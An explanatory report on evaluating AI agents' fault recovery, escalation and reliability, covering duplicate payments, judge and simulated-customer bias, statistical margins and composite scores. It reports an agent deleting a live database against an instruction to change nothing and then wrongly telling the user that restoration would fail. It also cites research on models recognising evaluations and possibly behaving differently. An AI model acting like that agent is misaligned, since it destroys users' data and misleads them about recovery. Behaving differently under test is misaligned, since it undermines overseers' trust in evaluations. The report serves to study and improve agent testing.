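Looking up the result before retrying a payment doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first payment is still in transit. The agent sees no payment in the account and sends another, and then both arrive. Frontier models duplicated the effect in 56% of such runs, and in 74% of runs in which the network delivered one request twice, which gives the agent no error to react to.

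Li proves that no agent can avoid the duplicate by checking alone unless it knows the longest time a request can be delayed. If the first request never went through, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. A delayed request looks exactly the same until it arrives, so the agent will send another in that case too. If the delay is long enough, both take effect.

Waiting before checking helps if the delay is short, as the share of runs with every effect exactly once shows.

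| Approach | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average run time with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| All services accept keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Keys fell short of 100% because agents sometimes sent the first request without one or made up a new key for the retry. Software that assigns one key to each intended action and reuses it for retries would prevent both mistakes.

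Frontier agents duplicated fewer effects when a service offered no lookup (13%) than when it offered one (about 30%). They asked a person in 87% of cases when there was no lookup, but when there was one they trusted its result, which could be out of date. The simulated person always knew the truth, but a real clerk may have to consult the same outdated information.

### Faults before and during the change

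If a payment order never reaches the bank, sending it again is harmless. In UndoBench's tests of such faults, all the recovery methods had conditional rates between 77% and 79%, and none duplicated an effect in a trial that succeeded without the fault.

A fault halfway through is much harder to repair. If a refund involves sending the money and then closing the order, the connection may fail between the two steps. Repeating both steps would send the money twice, and doing nothing would leave the order open. Sah and colleagues tested faults at all three points on four multi-step workflows, using the two newer models.

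| Recovery method | Fault before the change | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0.00% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0.00% | 45.98% |
| Local journal of changes | 76.68% | 0.00% | 45.57% |
| Look up, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

A key protects a single call, so it can't complete a half-finished series of calls. Looking up the result allowed only one of the four workflows to continue, in which the agent was moving traffic to a new version of a cloud service. The lookup confirmed that the new version was already running, so the agent went on to switch the traffic. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further command, and the method had no way to remove it. An agent in that position needs permission to repair the damage as well as information about it.

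### Effects that can and cannot be undone

An effect is reversible if the agent can restore the earlier state, for example by deleting a release tag. It is compensable if a further action, such as recovering an extra payment, can offset it. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as with an email that a customer has already read.

What counts as recovery depends on whether an effect is reversible, compensable or irreversible. For a reversible effect, a tester can require the original state. For a compensable one, the account balance should end up right, but the record will show the mistake and its correction, and the customer may have paid an overdraft fee before the correction. After an irreversible effect, the agent can only avoid repeating it, tell the people affected and limit the consequences. Li reasons that "a refunded double charge was still charged", so an agent that takes back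 a duplicate payment can earn credit for completing the task but not for acting exactly once.

UndoBench's recovery rates mostly measure whether agents avoid duplicates, because none of the methods it compares came with actions for reversing or offsetting an effect. With naive retry, conditional recovery was 33.27% for nine compensable workflows and 48.05% for two irreversible ones. The second rate combines one workflow that always recovered with one that never did, so it doesn't show that irreversible effects are easier to recover from.

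Li found no sign that agents take more care with actions they can't undo. After an unclear fault, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Choosing a repair by type of fault

Retrying works for only some faults, so *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests an orchestrator (the software that coordinates an agent's steps) that diagnoses a fault before choosing a repair. It retries after a timeout, corrects a badly formed request, fetches outdated information again and checks contradictory results against another source. A limit on repairs prevents endless loops.

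On 100 invented tasks with different rates of injected faults, this orchestrator succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone and 93.8% for making a new plan after every fault. These averages include runs without faults. The advantage was larger when each method could attempt only one repair. The orchestrator then succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. With five attempts, all three exceeded 99%. In a separate test, removing the diagnosis lowered the orchestrator's success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%, so the choice of repair seems to matter.

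The researchers designed both the faults and the repairs, and used fixed rules in place of a language model in these tests. When a real model operated the tools, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so those runs showed no difference in completion. The fault schedules may also have differed between methods, because the random seed for each fault depended partly on the method.

The tools mainly looked up information or did calculations, so an unnecessary retry did no damage, whereas repeating a payment would. Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter checks and possibly human confirmation for actions with irreversible effects. An orchestrator that handles payments would therefore have to select a repair based on the type of effect as well as the type of fault.

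### How long the damage lasts

Suppose the assistant sends a duplicate $80 payment at 10:00. A clerk notices at 10:20 and stops the assistant from making payments at 10:25, and the shop gets the money back at 14:00. The time to detection is 20 minutes, the time to containment (when the damage stops growing) is 25 minutes, and the time to restoration is four hours. All three are measured from when the fault occurs. Some operators start the clock at detection, which makes a fault that went unnoticed for a week look like it was fixed quickly.

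Average repair times are also misleading if they leave out faults that nobody repairs. Suppose an assistant repairs four faults in 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes and never repairs a fifth. Its average over the repaired faults is 3.5 minutes. Another assistant repairs the same four faults equally fast and the fifth after 30 minutes. Its average is 8.8 minutes, so it looks slower even though it did strictly better.

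If the tester watched every fault for an hour, a fair report for the first assistant would be "four of five repaired within 60 minutes, median 4 minutes". The median covers all five faults, because the unrepaired one ranks as the longest even though its final repair time is unknown. The tester can also count the unrepaired fault as 60 minutes, which gives an average of 14.8 minutes, but this average depends on the cut-off, so the tester needs to report both.

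In a live service, some faults will have begun only minutes before the report and may still be unrepaired. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each of these open faults as unrepaired for as long as it was observed, then drops it from later calculations. No method can include a duplicate payment that nobody has noticed, so a shop also needs to check a random sample of its payments.

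### Two deleted databases

Public accounts of production incidents rarely give all these times. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Grigorev, is an exception. On 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources, and Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates. He then copied over an archive containing the old file. The agent unpacked the archive and ran Terraform's delete command, which destroyed a live course platform, including its database and all the backups he could see.

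People both detected the deletion, which happened at about 11 pm, and restored the database. Grigorev noticed almost immediately because he checked the platform and found it down, but the command had already finished, so there was nothing left to contain. At about 12:30 am, Amazon's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see, and the database was working again at about 10 pm, roughly 23 hours after the deletion.

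Grigorev writes that support restored everything and that one table had 1,943,200 rows afterwards, but he does not say how many it had before the deletion. Automatic backups ran at 2 am, so if support used the latest one, up to 21 hours of students' work could be missing. Reports of restoration time therefore need to state how much data was lost. Grigorev also blames himself, because he rejected the agent's advice to keep the two projects separate and because he let it run the commands.

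In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. SFist (2025) reports that Replit attributed the agent's claim to hallucination. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might never have recovered the data. Neither account gives precise times.

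Operators can test whether restoration works before they need it. Every night, Grigorev now has software create a copy of his database from the latest backup and run a query on it.

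## What distorts the measurements, and how to report them together

A restored database can be tested directly by running a query. Most results for an AI agent are less direct, because a judge model grades the agent, another model simulates the customer, and a few dozen tasks represent months of work. Any of these can change a score by more than the difference between two competing systems.

### Judges that contradict themselves

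Automated judges have particular trouble with handovers. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested customer-service agents on telecom and retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges. In some telecom tasks, the customer's SIM card is locked and only a person may unlock it, so the agent should diagnose the lock and transfer the customer. Given similar conversations and the same prompt, each judge counted the transfer as a success in one run, because the agent had done all it could, and as a failure in another, because the problem remained unsolved.

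The original rubric allowed a transfer only if it was "absolutely necessary". Purwar and Choudhary rewrote it to name the locked SIM as a valid reason, which settled two of the disputed cases but left three with split verdicts. Under the new wording, the judge must still decide whether the agent "resolved" the task, and a correct transfer leaves the SIM locked, which may explain the remaining splits.

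A rubric can avoid this conflict with separate factual questions: whether a rule required a person, whether the agent had finished the checks it was allowed to make, and whether the customer's problem is solved. Ordinary code can then turn the answers into a score. For the locked SIM, the answers are yes, yes and no, so the tester reports both a correct escalation and an unsolved problem.

The results also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5 treated most transfers as justified, including some that should have counted as failures, and the pass rates it gave were up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. The two disagreed even more about clarifying questions. In one retail condition, GPT-4.1 considered 97% of the agent's questions necessary, while GPT-5 considered only 25% necessary. An operator relying on GPT-5 would want to retrain an agent that, according to GPT-4.1, almost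 never asks needlessly.

Even a judge with constant error rates makes agents look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct handovers and 30% of wrong ones. If 60 of one agent's 100 handovers are correct, the judge accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, or 66 in total. If 80 of another agent's 100 are correct, it accepts 72 correct and 6 wrong ones, or 78 in total. The measured difference is 12 points, but the real difference is 20. A tester who has measured both acceptance rates on cases labelled by people can correct for this. For the first agent, (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true rate of 60%.

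### Customers who are too easy to serve

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same. The simulators gave complete information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of pushing back. They also rated the agent higher than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeded people's by 18% of the rating scale.

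These habits matter especially for tests of escalation and recovery. If a customer volunteers everything, the refund assistant has little to ask about, and if the customer never objects, there is one less sign that something has gone wrong.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The gap was smaller for one of the six measures, the agent's success rate. After tasks were sorted by difficulty, this rate differed by an average of 9.6 points between people and the closest simulator, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. Zhou and colleagues still report that agents succeeded more often with simulators than with real people.

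A small average error can hide much larger errors on subsets of tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks that a GPT-4o agent had solved in half of its simulated runs overall. With people in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated rate. But it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three of five simulated runs.

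The first of these gaps is partly an artefact, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success. A task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks probably ended up in the hardest group through bad luck. Luck explains the second gap less easily, although each group contained only three tasks.

The simulation also matched some customers better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulated rate of 50% is close for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate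 across all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Three hundred runs of thirty tasks

Suppose a tester runs the refund assistant ten times on each of 30 tasks, and it succeeds in 240 of the 300 runs, or 80%. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 4.5 percentage points. But if the assistant always succeeds on 24 of the tasks and always fails on the other six, the repeat runs add no information. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the margin is about 14 points.

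Most agents fall between these extremes. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. With 10 runs per task and a ρ of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the 300 runs contain as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the margin is about 11 points. A simple correction, which statisticians call clustering by task, is to calculate one success rate per task and base the interval on how much those 30 rates vary.

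Testing more models on the same tasks doesn't remove the problem, because fifteen models on 26 tasks give 390 combinations but still only 26 tasks to generalise from. To compare two models, the tester should subtract their success rates task by task and calculate the interval from those differences, so that shared task difficulty cancels out.

Detecting rare failures takes far more cases. If an assistant pays twice in 1% of cases, a test of 300 independent cases will find no double payments about 5% of the time. A clean record over 300 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 refunds a month, that could mean 100 double payments. For n cases with no failures, the upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

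Repeats can weaken this conclusion too. If the 300 clean runs are ten repeats of 30 tasks, and each task always turns out the same way, the limit is 9.5%. The failure must also be possible in each case counted. If a fifth of requests need a clerk, a tester needs 1,500 ordinary requests to get 300 chances to observe a missed escalation, or a sample weighted towards risky requests, as in an audit.

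### When a system recognises the test

A larger sample doesn't help if the system behaves differently during tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, cites research in which models detected that they were being evaluated. This suggests that they may behave differently in use, but it doesn't establish how often they do or how much difference it makes.

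The refund assistant could find plenty of clues that it is being tested, such as unusually cooperative customers or a payment service that fails in one call out of five. It might then ask a clerk more often than in real work if its training rewarded caution in such situations, or less often if its training rewarded finishing benchmark tasks. The tester therefore can't assume that recognizing a test always makes a system look better.

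Comparing tests with live behaviour can help show whether the assistant acts differently when tested. Suppose it escalates 25% of test requests but only 15% of live ones. The live requests may be easier. To find out, the shop can copy a sample of them into the test environment, with the names changed. If the assistant escalates about 15% of the copies, the difference comes from the requests. If it escalates about 25%, something in the test environment affects its behaviour. The assistant may recognise the test, but the cause could also be the simulated customers or a tool that works slightly differently.

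Rao and colleagues collected obstacles to live monitoring from 87 papers and from three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 with experts from government, industry and universities. They found no trusted standards for what to monitor or how. Correct answers for live cases are often late, too expensive or unavailable, which makes it hard for an operator to count missed escalations or tell whether performance is slowly drifting.

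Another obstacle is that developers and service providers each see only part of what happens, and logs may be scattered across several systems. For example, a shop knows which refunds went wrong, while its model supplier knows when the model changed. Privacy law can stop them from combining their records, and companies have little incentive to publish incidents. Customer surveys don't easily fill the gap, and one participant expected pop-up surveys to attract mainly unhappy users. Monitoring also takes money and staff time, and rapid releases can make a monitoring plan out of date.

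The study catalogues the obstacles that experts and papers mention, so it can't rank them by how much they distort results. Still, how people interact with AI systems came up more in the workshops than in the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it.

### Twelve metrics and one composite

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined many of these measurements in one study. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on the 165 questions of GAIA, which require web research, file handling and calculation. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups.

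| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults; under changed data formats; under reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

They measure consistency of outcome by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, but one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs sometimes agree by chance.

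Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Improved calibration was one of the better results, particularly for Claude models, but every model remained severely overconfident on τ-bench. Newer models were somewhat better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults, which is surprising given how much faults lowered agents' performance in other studies. One reason is that about 90% of the faults were explicit errors such as timeouts, and very few were the silent kind that agents tend to miss.

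The published pseudocode suggests another reason. After injecting a fault, the test software retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent receives an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of faults. Since faults affect 20% of calls, the agent would see an error in only about 2% of them. In the written description, the agent makes the retries, so the pseudocode may not match what ran. If it does match, the high scores mostly reflect faults that the agents never had to handle.

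The composite score gives three of the four groups equal weight:

- consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resources) / 3, where trajectory averages the two metrics for actions
- robustness = (faults + formats + wording) / 3
- predictability = 1 − Brier score
- reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have an excellent average safety score. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a separate, hard limit.

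But their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where the most severe violations have a weight of 1 and the mildest 0.25. An agent that commits one of the most severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits one of the mildest in 4% of tasks. Operators therefore need the number of violations at each severity level. For a refund service, the type of violation matters too, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

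The composite also depends on accuracy more than its purpose suggests. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91 for predictability, while one that succeeds on 60% and always states 60% scores 0.76, even though both are perfectly calibrated and neither can tell its successes from its failures. None of the twelve metrics measures whether an agent asks for help when it should or changes its behaviour when the rules change.

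### Equal averages, different assistants

With a single score, an operator can compare versions of a system, and a vendor can't advertise whichever of twelve metrics looks best. But the score depends on how the metrics are weighted, and weighting them equally is also a choice. Suppose two refund assistants each receive 1,000 requests, of which 100 should go to a clerk.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
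|---|---|---|
| Calibration (1 − calibration error) | 90% | 90% |
| Success after a policy change, tested without clerks | 80% | 80% |
| Conditional recovery rate | 70% | 70% |
| Needed escalations made | 95 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Other requests handled alone | 135 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Escalation score (average of the two rates above) | 55% | 55% |
| Average of the four scores | 74% | 74% |

A sends 860 requests to clerks, and B sends 60. If a review costs $5 and each missed escalation leads to a $40 mistake, A costs $4,500 and B costs $3,700. If ten of the 100 cases involve expensive orders, where a mistake costs $400, and B misses all ten while A catches them, B's cost rises to $7,300 and A's stays at $4,500. The average is the same throughout, so it doesn't show that A should ask less often and that B needs a rule that sends expensive orders to a clerk.

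The four properties also affect one another. A's heavy use of clerks hides its poor adaptation. Suppose its success rate on the requests it handles alone falls from 95% to 80% when the policy changes, while the clerks always get theirs right. Because A handles only 140 requests alone, the whole service's success rate falls only from 99.3% to 97.2%. The shop would measure an adaptation gap of about 2 points, although A's own gap is 15 points.

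A failure to adapt can also show up as a failure to escalate. In the earlier example, an assistant was still 80% confident that a parcel was lost after the carrier's repairs had cut the true probability to 57%. If clerks are busy and the escalation threshold is 77.5%, the assistant will pay when it should ask a clerk. The records will show missed escalations, but lowering the assistant's confidence would help more than teaching it to ask.

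Escalation also limits how much anyone can learn about recovery. If a fault affects 5% of the requests that each assistant handles alone, A encounters 7 faults and B encounters 47. If A repairs 5 and B repairs 33, both recovery rates are about 70%, but A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92%.

### A minimal report

Percentages are hard to use without context. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", which leaves unclear what the 11% is a share of, which users it concerns and under what conditions. Their paper promotes their own testing programme and offers no trial results to support it, but the complaint is fair. A report on the refund assistant could avoid this problem by beginning with a table like this, which uses figures from the earlier examples.

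| Measure | Result | Based on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels really lost when confidence is 0.9 | 75% | 150 of 200 | 69% to 80% |
| Success with old policy, then with a change midway | 80%, 50% | 100 matched pairs | Drop of 19 to 41 points |
| Escalations that were justified | 70% | 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |
| Justified escalations that the assistant made | 80% | 700 made, about 180 missed | 64% to 89% |
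| Conditional recovery after a timeout | 70% | 56 of 80 | 59% to 79% |
| Double payments after a timeout | 0% | 0 of 300 | Below 1% |

These intervals are calculated as if every case were a different task. If some tasks repeat, the shop should cluster the cases by task and state the number of tasks and the number of runs. It should also report how often the assistant changed its behaviour when nothing relevant had changed, since the adaptation gap doesn't include those changes.

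At $5 each, the month's 1,000 reviews cost $5,000, including $1,500 for unnecessary ones. If each of the estimated 180 misses led to a $40 mistake, the misses cost $7,200. But the audit was compatible with anything from 80 to 390 misses, or $3,200 to $15,600. Misses are the largest estimated cost and the least certain, which is a good reason to spend the next month's testing budget on a bigger audit. Operators with different costs can recalculate from the counts.

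The report also has to identify the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools, escalation threshold and any automatic retries, and give the dates of the test. The shop should name the models that played the customer and judged the results, and state how often the judge agreed with people. It should explain how it chose the cases and who decided the right answers.

A new model version or a rewritten instruction can make the whole table out of date. The shop can rerun the same matched pairs after each update to see which results have changed, but it also needs some new cases, because its developers may have tuned the assistant to the old ones.
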